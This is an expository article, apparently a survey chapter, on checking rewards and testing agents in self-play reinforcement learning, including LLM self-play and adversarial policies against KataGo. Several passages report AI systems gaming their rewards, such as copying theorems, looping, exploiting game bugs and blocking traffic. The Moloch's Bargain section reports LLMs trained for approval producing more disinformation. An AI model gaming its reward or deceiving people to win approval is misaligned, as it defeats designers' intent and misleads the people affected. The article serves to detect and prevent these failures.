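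*CompassPlay* deals with this by multiplying the reward by a novelty factor, 1 minus the share of words and symbols that the two theorems have in common. A near-copy with a cosine of 1 and an overlap of 0.9 then earns 0.1, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.3 and an overlap of 0.4 earns 0.18. Copying fell below 0.5%. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 theorems, compared with 2,010 under the solve-rate reward, and it had reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time. Each method had only one run. In the coding experiment, the proposer couldn't copy the reference problems because it couldn't see them.

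### Answers with a proof

Another approach is to make the check on the solver as strong as possible. A program can pass ordinary tests and still be wrong, because they run it on only a few inputs. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used Verus, a tool that proves properties of programs written in Rust. The proposer writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do for every permitted input. The solver writes the program and whatever Verus needs to prove that it meets the specification, and trains only on programs that pass.

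The proposer in this system has no reward to exploit. It is a language model prompted with earlier specifications, each labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's success, and asked to write a new one at a given difficulty. This gives only rough control over difficulty. The solver passed 55% of attempts at specifications meant to be easy and 36% of attempts at those meant to be hard.

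Wilf and colleagues started from the specifications in three test sets, without the solutions, and compared their method with training on those specifications alone. The table shows the share of problems that a 3-billion-parameter model solved on the first attempt.

| Test set | Original specifications only | With proposed specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | 34.5% | 65.6% |
| MBPP | 3.8% | 36.8% |
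| HumanEval | 5.6% | 19.1% |

When the solver trained on all its answers, including those that failed the check, its success rate fell by about half. Hiding the difficulty labels lowered results by 5.6% on average, and always showing the proposer the same examples lowered them by 10.6%. So checking answers mattered far more than steering difficulty, which fits the weak effect of difficulty rewards in the coding experiments.

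Verification ensures that an answer meets its specification, but it doesn't test whether the specification is worthwhile. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order. The theorems full of "or" passed an equally strict checker. Only 47.7% of the distinct specifications were valid, so the software also had to discard many proposals before the solver could attempt them.

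### Playing games instead of setting problems

A model can avoid the problem of bad tasks by playing a game with fixed rules, where the opponent provides the difficulty. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models against themselves on tic-tac-toe, a very small form of poker and a simple negotiation game. The only reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move.

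The training improved the models' reasoning as well as their play. A 4-billion-parameter model's average on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included none of that material. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%. The benefit depended on the starting model, and a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions gained only 2 points.

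Language models had the familiar difficulties of self-play in a new form. One network played both sides, and the two seats in these games are not equal. If the first player wins 60% of games and loses 40%, it averages +0.2 whatever its skill, and the second player averages −0.2. Liu and colleagues therefore subtracted each seat's average from its reward, so that in this example a win counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second. Without this correction, training became unstable. The reward depended only on winning, not on the written reasoning, which shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. The models' average score on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

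The win rate in training was again uninformative. Against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier, the model won 52.3% of games near the start and 50.9% near the end. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the opponent kept pace, but the rock-paper-scissors learner that went in circles also broke even. The improvement on outside tests is better evidence of progress.

Even results against an outside opponent can be misleading. Liu and colleagues used Pig Dice, a dice game, to test a model that had been trained only on negotiation. It won 98.6% of its games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 1.1% against the models trained on tic-tac-toe and poker.

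### When the prize is approval

In all these systems a program decides who is right or who has won, but in many real competitions people choose the winner. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models for this kind of competition. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, two campaign statements for the same candidate or two social media posts about the same news story. Twenty simulated people, each a language model with a different personality, chose the one they preferred, and the model trained on the majority's choice. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

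Training therefore pushed the models toward what the audience preferred. The models had instructions to be truthful, but the reward did not depend on truthfulness.

The models became more persuasive to real people as well as to the simulated audience. When people compared pitches from one of the trained models with those from the original, they chose the trained model's 56.2% of the time. Another language model checked the texts for false claims and other harmful content. Such content became more frequent after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm.

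The relative increases sound dramatic because the starting rates were low. The largest was for disinformation in a Qwen model's social media posts, which rose by 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Misleading sales pitches by a Llama model rose by 14%, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches among the 1,024 products in the test.

The link between winning and lying was also weaker than the title suggests. In the tenth combination, disinformation in the Llama model's posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5% while the posts became more popular. In one of the sales experiments, the Qwen model's misleading pitches increased by more than half although its win rate hardly changed. Training for approval allowed falsehoods, but whether they became more common depended on the model and the subject.

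Competing for approval can even favour the truth. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to argue opposing answers to questions about a long text, with a language model as judge. The debaters' reward also depended on the judge's verdict, yet judges answered more accurately when the debaters had trained to win. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement. Debaters can attack each other's false claims, whereas the models writing rival sales pitches could not respond to each other, so a false claim lost its author votes only if a simulated shopper happened to doubt it.

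## How can a reward be checked before training?

Designers can find many faults in a reward with simple arithmetic before training. For example, in a simulated football match of 3,000 steps, a side might get 1 point for each goal and 0.001 points for each step in which it has the ball. The possession bonus is meant to teach agents early in training to win the ball, and it looks negligible next to a goal.

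### Rank a few imagined matches

The designer writes down a few matches, ranks them from best to worst, and calculates the reward each would receive. In these matches, one side or the other always has the ball.

| Match, best first | Return | Return minus the opponent's |
|---|---|---|
| Win 3–0 with 50% of possession | 4.5 | +3.0 |
| Win 1–0 with 40% of possession | 2.2 | +0.4 |
| Draw 0–0 with 80% of possession | 2.4 | +1.8 |
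| Lose 0–1 with 80% of possession | 2.4 | +0.8 |

A side that keeps the ball for 80% of the match and never shoots gets 2.4 points, more than a side that wins 1–0. Subtracting the opponent's reward doesn't fix this ranking, because the side that loses 0–1 still gets a higher reward than the side that wins 1–0.

This check covers only the matches that the designer thinks of. Skalse, Howe and colleagues' theorem on hackable rewards shows that almost any two different rewards disagree about some pair of policies, so if the check finds no disagreement, there is probably still one outside the listed matches. It helps to include a match in which both sides avoid each other and one that no current agent could play.

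### Add up the most each term can pay

Possession can earn 3,000 × 0.001 = 3 points over a whole match, as much as three goals. The same calculation would have revealed the problem with the standing bonus in sumo, which could reach 2,500 points in a 500-step match while a win was worth 1,000. It would also have revealed the problem with the lock bonus that *Territory Paint Wars* mistakenly gave at every step.

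Suppose the designer cuts the bonus to 0.0003, so that possession brings at most 0.9 points. A match with a goal then always earns more than a goalless one. But the agent has to choose how to play before it knows whether it will score, and a weak attacker can still earn more by not attacking. If attacking play averages 0.3 goals and 40% of possession, it earns 0.66 points, while keeping the ball for 80% of the match earns 0.72.

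Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, have a test for this. The designer picks a safe course of action and a gamble that can end well or badly, then finds the chance of success $p$ at which the two have equal returns:

$$G_{\text{safe}} = p\,G_{\text{good}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{bad}}$$

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 20 points for a crash. A completed trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0, and a crash halfway earns 5 − 20 = −15. This ranks the outcomes correctly, but driving and parking have equal expected returns at $p = 0.6$, so a car that crashes on almost 40% of its trips, or about once every 20 kilometres, still scores better than a parked one. To move the break-even point to one crash per 100,000 kilometres, the designer would need a penalty of 100,000 points. The earlier sumo calculation was the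 same kind of test.

One objection is that a huge penalty teaches an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start with a better policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its full value as the agent improves.

These sums leave out discounting, which can change the answer. With $\gamma = 0.995$, holding the ball forever at 0.001 per step is worth 0.001/0.005 = 0.2 points, so a certain goal within about 320 steps is worth more. With $\gamma = 0.9995$, holding it for the whole match is worth about 1.55, more than any single goal. The sum is therefore worth doing twice, once without discounting to see which behavior the reward itself favors, and once with the discount factor the agent will use.

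### Look for loops and for reasons to delay the end

Next, the designer looks for short sequences of events that return the game to an earlier state, and adds up the reward for each. If the total is positive, an agent can keep collecting reward by repeating the sequence until the game ends, as the bicycle agent did by circling its starting point. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites agents that looped for small repeated rewards in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

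In self-play, some reward loops need both players. If a side gets 0.01 points for winning the ball back and loses nothing for giving it away, two sides can hand it back and forth and both gain points. Subtracting the opponent's reward from each side's own removes that gain.

The designer should also ask whether either side gains by prolonging the game or ending it early. If the football match ends at the first goal, a side that can keep the ball for 80% of the remaining 2,000 steps earns 1.6 points by not scoring and 1 by scoring at once. Pan and colleagues mention an agent that was trained to play the video game Pong with a reward learned from human judgements and kept hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. A penalty for each step instead encourages agents to end the game early. If the penalty is 0.005 points per step and 1 point for a defeat, an agent with 400 steps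 left loses 2 points by holding out for a draw and only 1 by conceding immediately.

All this assumes that the game works as its makers think. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane in the game Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level, where it survived without doing anything. Reading the reward would not have revealed this bug. If a test run shows odd behaviour, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of the recorded game with the return of the same game with the odd part edited out. A higher return for the original points to a loophole in the reward.

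### Test the shaping terms

The designer then checks whether each term that doesn't measure the result meets the conditions for leaving equilibria unchanged. The term must be the change in a potential, use the agent's own discount factor, and count the potential as 0 when the game ends. Garrido-Merchán stresses that the potential must depend only on the state, not on the other players' actions.

The possession bonus fails the check because it rewards a side for staying in a state rather than for reaching one. A potential of 0.1 for having the ball would pass, because a side would gain about 0.1 on winning the ball and lose about 0.1 on losing it or when the match ends. Hoarding the ball would therefore bring no extra reward.

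The algebra of potentials also provides a way to test the code. The designer runs a few hundred games between random players from the same starting position and adds up the discounted shaping rewards in each. The total should be $-\Phi(s_0)$ every time. Any other total indicates a fault, such as a nonzero potential at the end of the game, a mismatched discount factor or a bonus not derived from the potential. Random games may miss a fault in a rarely visited state. The test also covers only the shaping, so it can't detect a fault in the underlying reward or predict which equilibrium the agents will find.

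### Checking published rewards

Knox and colleagues applied checks like these to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. Under the first four of their eight checks, a reward is faulty if it contains unsafe shaping, ranks outcomes differently from people, tolerates too much risk or has a loophole that agents can learn. The other four look for signs that a reward may be faulty: a missing consideration, a consideration counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

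They judged that at least 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping, such as bonuses for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. Of the ten publications they studied closely, eight had shaped rewards. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

Nine of the ten rewards were described in enough detail to calculate returns. In seven of the nine, a car that crashes halfway to its destination scores higher than one that stays parked. The other two score the parked car higher, but all nine fail the test of risk, because a car that crashes as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would score higher than a parked one. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as that teenager and still score the same as a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world standards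 don't apply to it.

These faults are in the rewards and do not show how the trained cars drove. An agent that can easily avoid crashes may do so even if the penalty for crashing is small. The test matters most when driving more safely means making less progress, because the reward then determines how much risk is worth taking.

### What happens when people tune a reward by trial and error

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines the effects of this practice in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is meant to be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward consists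 of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed with thirsty or not thirsty.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between those for two learning rates. Comparisons between four algorithms on a smaller set of 107 rewards gave values from −0.08 to 0.25. In this task, at least, a reward's performance with one algorithm is almost no help in predicting its performance with another.

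Under one of the 107 reward functions, agents were fed for 232,055 steps over all of training with the DDQN algorithm, but for only 107 steps with A2C. Booth and colleagues chose this case because the gap was extreme. When they repeated the test 30 times, the gap was smaller but still clear.

They then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings within an hour. The results were poor for so simple a task:

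- 53% submitted a reward that did not express the task in every layout. Most of the rewards were right when food and water were close together, and many failed when they were far apart.
- 68% (15 of the 22 people whom the researchers could assess) overfitted their reward. They had tried and rejected a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.
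- 97% added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task from a plain reward for being fed.

The figure for overfitting needs some caution. "Clearly better" meant 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 games, or four per game, and one win with any of three algorithms was enough. Participants also knew that the researchers would judge their reward together with their own choice of algorithm and pay a bonus for the best results, so fitting one to the other was a sensible way to compete. This fitting becomes a problem when somebody reuses the reward with a different algorithm, or compares two algorithms on a reward tuned for one of them.

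The participants' remarks help explain the first figure, which is harder to excuse. Of the 30, 83% scored each state by how good it seemed, without considering how the scores would add up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. The ranking is defensible, but as a reward these scores make standing at the water and drinking forever the best policy, at about 0.3 points per step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of getting there without becoming thirsty, and it loses a point for every step it spends hungry and thirsty. Adding up the rewards in two imagined games, one spent drinking and one spent fetching food, would have exposed the mistake.

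Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward. The first defines the task, stays fixed, and is used to judge the results. Designers may tune the second to help an algorithm learn. The researchers tested only one game, which had no opponents. In self-play, a designer could also overfit a reward to the choice of opponents.

### A reward that works until the agent improves

Trial and error is also weak because designers usually tune a reward on small or briefly trained agents. To test what happens as agents become more capable, Pan and colleagues wrote nine imperfect rewards for four simulated tasks and trained networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In five of the nine cases, larger networks scored higher on the written reward and lower on the true one. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size,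 as the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

The clearest example is a motorway with a slip road. The true aim was to keep journeys short, but the written reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge the car they controlled into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. If another car merges and all 21 then travel at 25, the average is 25. If it stops on the slip road instead, the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, so the written reward is higher even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

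A designer who had tested this reward on the smaller networks would have seen sensible driving and no hint of the change to come. Checking how well the two rewards agree in practice is not a reliable safeguard either. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, the written and true rewards were positively correlated even in games played by the trained agents, and hacking occurred anyway. (The motorway was an exception, with a negative correlation.)

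The kind of mistake in a reward seems to matter. Four of the nine rewards covered the right things with the wrong weights, and only one of these led to a lower true reward as networks grew. The other five measured the wrong thing, left something out or looked at only part of the road, and four of them led to a lower true reward. Nine cases are too few for a rule, but it may help to look for missing considerations before fine-tuning the weights. More capable agents don't always do worse. In Riverraid, larger networks flew better, and the training reward and true reward usually rose together.

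The ranking check requires asking how a perfect player would earn the most reward. Imagined matches based on what current agents do would not have included the car that stopped.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

All the checks so far rely on somebody thinking of the right example. A more systematic check is to calculate how far the written reward is from a reference reward. For many tasks nobody can write down a reference reward, but in a competitive game the competition reward can serve as one.

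Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work, because rewards with very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that removes such differences. It first puts each reward $R$ into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

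Here $s$, $a$ and $s'$ are a state, an action and the next state, and the average is over randomly drawn states $S$ and $S'$ and actions $A$. If a designer adds a potential, the reward for one move out of $s$ changes by the same amount as the average reward for moves out of $s$, and the two changes cancel. The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a large collection of moves:

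$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. It stays the same under potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive constant and the addition of a constant. Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by playing optimally for the written reward. The limit shrinks to zero with the distance, but it contains a factor that can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 1,000 states and five actions, that factor can reach 5 million, so the limit is seldom useful as a numerical bound.

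The result also depends on which moves the collection contains. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward in a maze except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Measured on random play, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.036 for a learned reward. Yet agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, while those trained on the learned reward averaged −5.5. When the collection mixed random and expert play, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) covers the related problem of comparing rewards when the designer has data on few of the possible moves. A broad collection also has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC can query a learned reward on moves unlike any in the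 reward's training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of distances with stronger guarantees. These distances also ignore differences between rewards that disappear on average. If half of all shots score, a reward of 1 per goal is equivalent to a reward of 0.5 per shot. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. It sets upper and lower bounds on the possible loss, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. A small distance therefore rules out a large loss, while a large distance means that some policy change would improve the return under the written reward but substantially reduce it under the intended one.

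On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a larger task with a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues had to use samples to estimate the distance. They got about 0.9 for two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, and 1.7 for two opposite ones. The estimates still ranked four rewards in the expected order of distance from the true reward, but a designer couldn't have used any single estimate to accept or reject a reward.

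### Distances when several players learn

Neither EPIC nor STARC covers several players who learn at once, which Skalse and colleagues list as future work. A designer can freeze the opponent and measure the distance between two rewards from one player's side, but this can miss a change in the equilibrium, as it does with the rock bonus from the first section. Against a fixed throw in rock-paper-scissors, EPIC depends only on the correlation between the three rewards with the bonus and the three without it. The distance is 0.14 against a player who always throws rock, 0.09 against paper and 0.06 against scissors, and the bonus doesn't change the best reply to any of these throws. When both players learn, however, the bonus moves the equilibrium to a mix that loses to scissors.

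*Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) defines a distance based on equilibria, but for games in which each player makes a single choice. For longer games, the nearest result comes from Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who study how to infer players' rewards from their play. They point out that a game's equilibria can differ in value, so comparing values, as one does for a single agent, is not enough. One of their lemmas instead limits what a player could gain by leaving an equilibrium that someone calculated with the wrong reward. If the rules of the game are right and the written reward differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$ at any step, it follows that the gain is at most

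$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The limit has a factor of 2 because the error can both overstate the value of the equilibrium and understate the value of the alternative. The possession bonus is never negative, so it can only overstate the value of the equilibrium, and the limit halves. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and the original bonus of 0.001, two sides in equilibrium under the written reward could each still gain up to 0.2 goals by changing policy. Without discounting, the limit is three goals per match, which is also the largest total possession bonus a side can collect in a match. With several players, the designer can therefore use that total as a limit on what a side could gain by changing policy, provided that training reaches an equilibrium of the written game.

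## How can one tell that a trained agent has learned the wrong thing?

A reward that passes every check on paper can still produce a bad agent if the simulated game or the training opponents are flawed, so designers also have to test the agent itself. They can learn a good deal with few resources by examining training records and running extra games between existing agents. The most demanding test is to train a new agent solely to beat the finished one.

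### What the training records show

The win rate in self-play is nearly useless as a test. In *Territory Paint Wars*, it stayed near 50% while the agents lost the ability to beat a random player.

The average return can mislead even more, because it may rise as play gets worse. In the earlier sumo calculation, two evenly matched wrestlers roughly double their average return when they stand still instead of fighting. A designer who logs only the reward sees an improvement. Logging the share of matches that someone wins would reveal the problem, because that share falls to zero.

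The intended objective is worth logging separately from the reward. In self-play, wins minus losses cancels between the two sides, so the log needs a quantity that doesn't cancel.

Some faults show up only in an agent's behaviour. Ding found that self-play on the Atari game Boxing sometimes produced an agent that stayed in a corner and avoided all contact. This isn't a bad strategy against average opponents, which may not even find the agent, so its results can look respectable. Counting punches or seconds spent in the corner would expose the fault, but somebody has to think of the right thing to count. In hide-and-seek, for example, nobody would have thought to count how often seekers rode on boxes until one did it. Watching a sample of games is slower, but it can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to count.

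### How a rating can hide a fatal weakness

Researchers often rank agents by Elo rating. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the ratings of two players, the predicted chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_B-E_A)/400}}$$

After each game the winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down, by more if the result was a surprise.

Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If all three play each other equally often, each wins half its games and their ratings are equal. The rating formula then predicts an even game for every pair, even though the same player always wins.

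An uneven schedule makes the error worse. If A plays 90 games against B and 10 against C, while B and C play 10 games against each other, A wins 90% of its games. The ratings that best fit these results put A about 206 points above C, so the formula gives A a 77% chance of beating C, but A loses to C every time. More games in the same proportions would not correct the error, because a single number per player can't represent a cycle. A table of results for each pair shows the cycle directly.

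### Outside opponents and cross-play

A falling win rate against a fixed outside opponent is a clear warning, because only the agent has changed. A high win rate is weaker evidence that the agent has learned the right thing, especially if the opponent follows a script. Ding trained an agent that completed the single-player game of *Street Fighter II*, with its twelve computer-controlled characters, in over 60% of attempts. Another agent, trained only against the game's hardest built-in opponent, lost about 99% of its games to an agent trained to beat it.

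Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. Lanctot and colleagues turned it into a measure called joint policy correlation. They run the same training several times, changing only the random seed, and each run produces a player 1 and a player 2. Every player 1 then plays 100 games with every player 2, and the two players' average combined reward goes into a table. The diagonal of the table holds the pairs that trained together. If $\bar D$ is the average on the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average everywhere else, the proportional loss is

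$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

In the laser-tag game mentioned earlier, a player earns a point for hitting the other twice with a light beam. On the smallest map, agents that had trained together averaged 30.44 points, while agents that had trained separately averaged 20.03, or 34.2% less. The gap grew to 71.7% on the largest map, where players see less of the arena.

The loss was close to zero in two other games, at 0.3% in one where players collect apples and 2.2% in one where both players have to reach their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these games need no coordination. A small loss may therefore mean only that the game doesn't test how an agent plays with others it didn't train with.

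An agent can also have a small loss and still play poorly. In the destination game, the training method that worked so well in laser tag removed the loss entirely, but its agents scored only about 91 points with strangers, compared with 106 for ordinary agents. Reports should therefore always give the averages $\bar D$ and $\bar O$ alongside the ratio.

The formula also fails in a zero-sum game because the combined reward is always zero, so the designer has to look at each pair's win rate instead. A weakness that every run shares will not show up in any table of this kind.

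### Melting Pot

A stronger test uses unfamiliar players chosen for the purpose. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 games with over 250 test scenarios. Agents may train in a game without limit, but they never meet the other players in the tests beforehand. In a resident scenario, the tested agents are the majority and a few strangers join them. In a visitor scenario, the tested agents are the minority and may have to adapt to the strangers' conventions.

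In one game, for example, sixteen players plant and eat berries of three colours. A berry's chance of ripening is proportional to the number of plants of its colour, so an unripe field of one colour ripens three times as fast as an evenly mixed one. Each player earns 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. In one visitor scenario, four agents that prefer red join twelve players who plant green. A player that prefers red and eats whatever ripens averages 4/3 of a point per berry in a mixed field and 1 point in a green one. But the green field supplies three times as many berries, so the visitors do best by planting green too.

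The main score is the average return of the tested agents. Agapiou and colleagues also suggest recording the strangers' returns, to find out whether the tested agents do well at other players' expense.

Agents trained with three standard learning algorithms, for a billion steps each, scored close to random when they played with strangers in three groups of games, including cooking and capture the flag. In one cooking scenario, a player that acted at random did better than every trained agent, because it stayed out of the strangers' way while the trained agents interfered with them.

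Even these scores can be misleading. Agapiou and colleagues rescaled them so that 0 was usually the score of a random player and 1 was the score of an agent trained on the test itself. In a game about collecting coins, the random player did so badly that all the trained agents looked good by comparison, but watching them play showed that none had learned to cooperate.

A later contest shows that people can overfit to such tests too. Entries from 23 teams played 51 scenarios that the organisers had held back. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed the results with a statistical model that infers abilities from scores and the demands of each scenario. The top entries tended to score highest where cooperation was not needed, and some lower-scoring entries appeared to cooperate better. The winner used a hand-written policy tailored to particular games. The inferred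 abilities depend on people's labels for what each scenario demands, and Tešić and colleagues want to improve those labels. But the winner's method is good evidence that an entry can get a high average score without having general social skill.

Researchers still use both the games and the method. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applies resident and visitor tests to language-model agents. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports that its method scored best among those it compared in a two-player mining game from Melting Pot. Melting Pot has more than 50 games, so a result in one is weak evidence about the others.

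### Training an opponent to beat the agent

All these tests depend on existing opponents. A designer can instead freeze the finished agent and train a new one, called an exploiter, solely to beat it. Any ordinary single-agent learning algorithm can be used to train the exploiter.

Let $u(\mu,\pi)$ be the average payoff of an opponent $\mu$ against the agent $\pi$, and $v$ the value of the game to that opponent. Any exploiter $\hat\mu$ that training finds sets a lower bound on the agent's exploitability:

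$$\max_\mu u(\mu,\pi) - v \;\ge\; u(\hat\mu,\pi) - v$$

An exploiter is an opponent trained specifically to beat the agent. If it wins 80% of games that should be even, the agent's weakness is at least that large, since a better exploiter might win more often. A 50% win rate is inconclusive because the agent may be sound or the exploiter may have learned badly.

Ding used this test to compare training methods, first on two small random games in which each step's reward lay between −1 and 1. Against agents trained by self-play, the exploiter gained 0.45 points per game in the first game and 1.24 in the second. Against agents from response-oracle training, which calculates which saved policies to train against, it gained 0.13 and 0.57. Against agents from Ding's own method, which estimates an equilibrium at every step of the game, it gained 0.10 and 0.02.

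In four of six video games, agents trained with response oracles were less exploitable than self-play agents. They were more exploitable in the other two, Pong and Double Dunk. In Boxing, the exploiter gained 99 points against self-play agents and 67 against response-oracle agents.

Ding's comparison in a two-player version of *Street Fighter II* included league training. Ding reports the exploiter's win rate, so 50% would mean the exploiter found no weakness. The two numbers in each cell are for agents playing on the left and on the right of the screen.

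| Training method | Best Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents learning against each other | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Response oracles | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Built-in opponent only | not given | 99% / 99% |

Going by its rating, the best league agent on the left should beat the best agent on the right from the first row about 95% of the time, yet an exploiter beats both of them more than 90% of the time. The league had also trained for about fourteen times as many steps. Ding concludes that training with several agents makes policies more robust. The table supports this, but the improvement is only a few percentage points, and the results varied by up to five points between seeds.

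People could beat the trained agents too. Ding reports that some simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment, worked rather consistently.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a bad player

The Street Fighter agents weren't especially strong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested whether better players have fewer such weaknesses, using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

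KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of future positions the program examines for each move. KataGo plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe without search, and is much stronger than any human with 4,096 visits.

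Wang and colleagues trained an adversary from scratch against frozen copies of KataGo. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program and learn little, so they started with an early version of KataGo and moved to later ones as the adversary improved. The adversary could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. It claimed one corner of the board and scattered stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, as players do when they see nothing left to gain. The adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which computer programs use because the scoring needs no judgement, an area containing both sides' stones counts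 for neither. The adversary got points for its corner, and KataGo got almost nothing for the rest.

This arguably isn't a real defeat, because human players would agree that the scattered stones were lost and remove them before counting, and KataGo would then win easily. KataGo had trained under the computer rules, so it could be expected to play correctly under them. But the result could still be a quirk of scoring, unrelated to how well KataGo has learned Go.

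In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside its own safe territory. Games then usually continue until every point on the board has a clear owner, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program, which was otherwise about as strong as before.

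Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the program without search and 95.7% against the program with 4,096 visits. It also worked against the original, unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

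The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. At ten million visits, a single move can take over an hour on a good home computer, so more search is not a practical fix.

This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The attack doesn't rely on the scoring rules. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

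Both adversaries play Go badly. They beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. Such cycles should have become rare at KataGo's level, according to the spinning-top argument.

### Why self-play missed it

A wrong reward doesn't explain the ring weakness, because KataGo learned from who won its games, with no bonus for building rings. It also learned to predict other things, such as who would own each point, but only to speed up training. It doesn't use those predictions to choose moves.

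The more likely explanation is that KataGo trained against copies of itself. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, since a copy that finds one will exploit it until the other adapts. But both copies share the same misjudgements. If KataGo wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, it is unlikely to attack one when it plays the other side, so neither copy learns that the ring is vulnerable.

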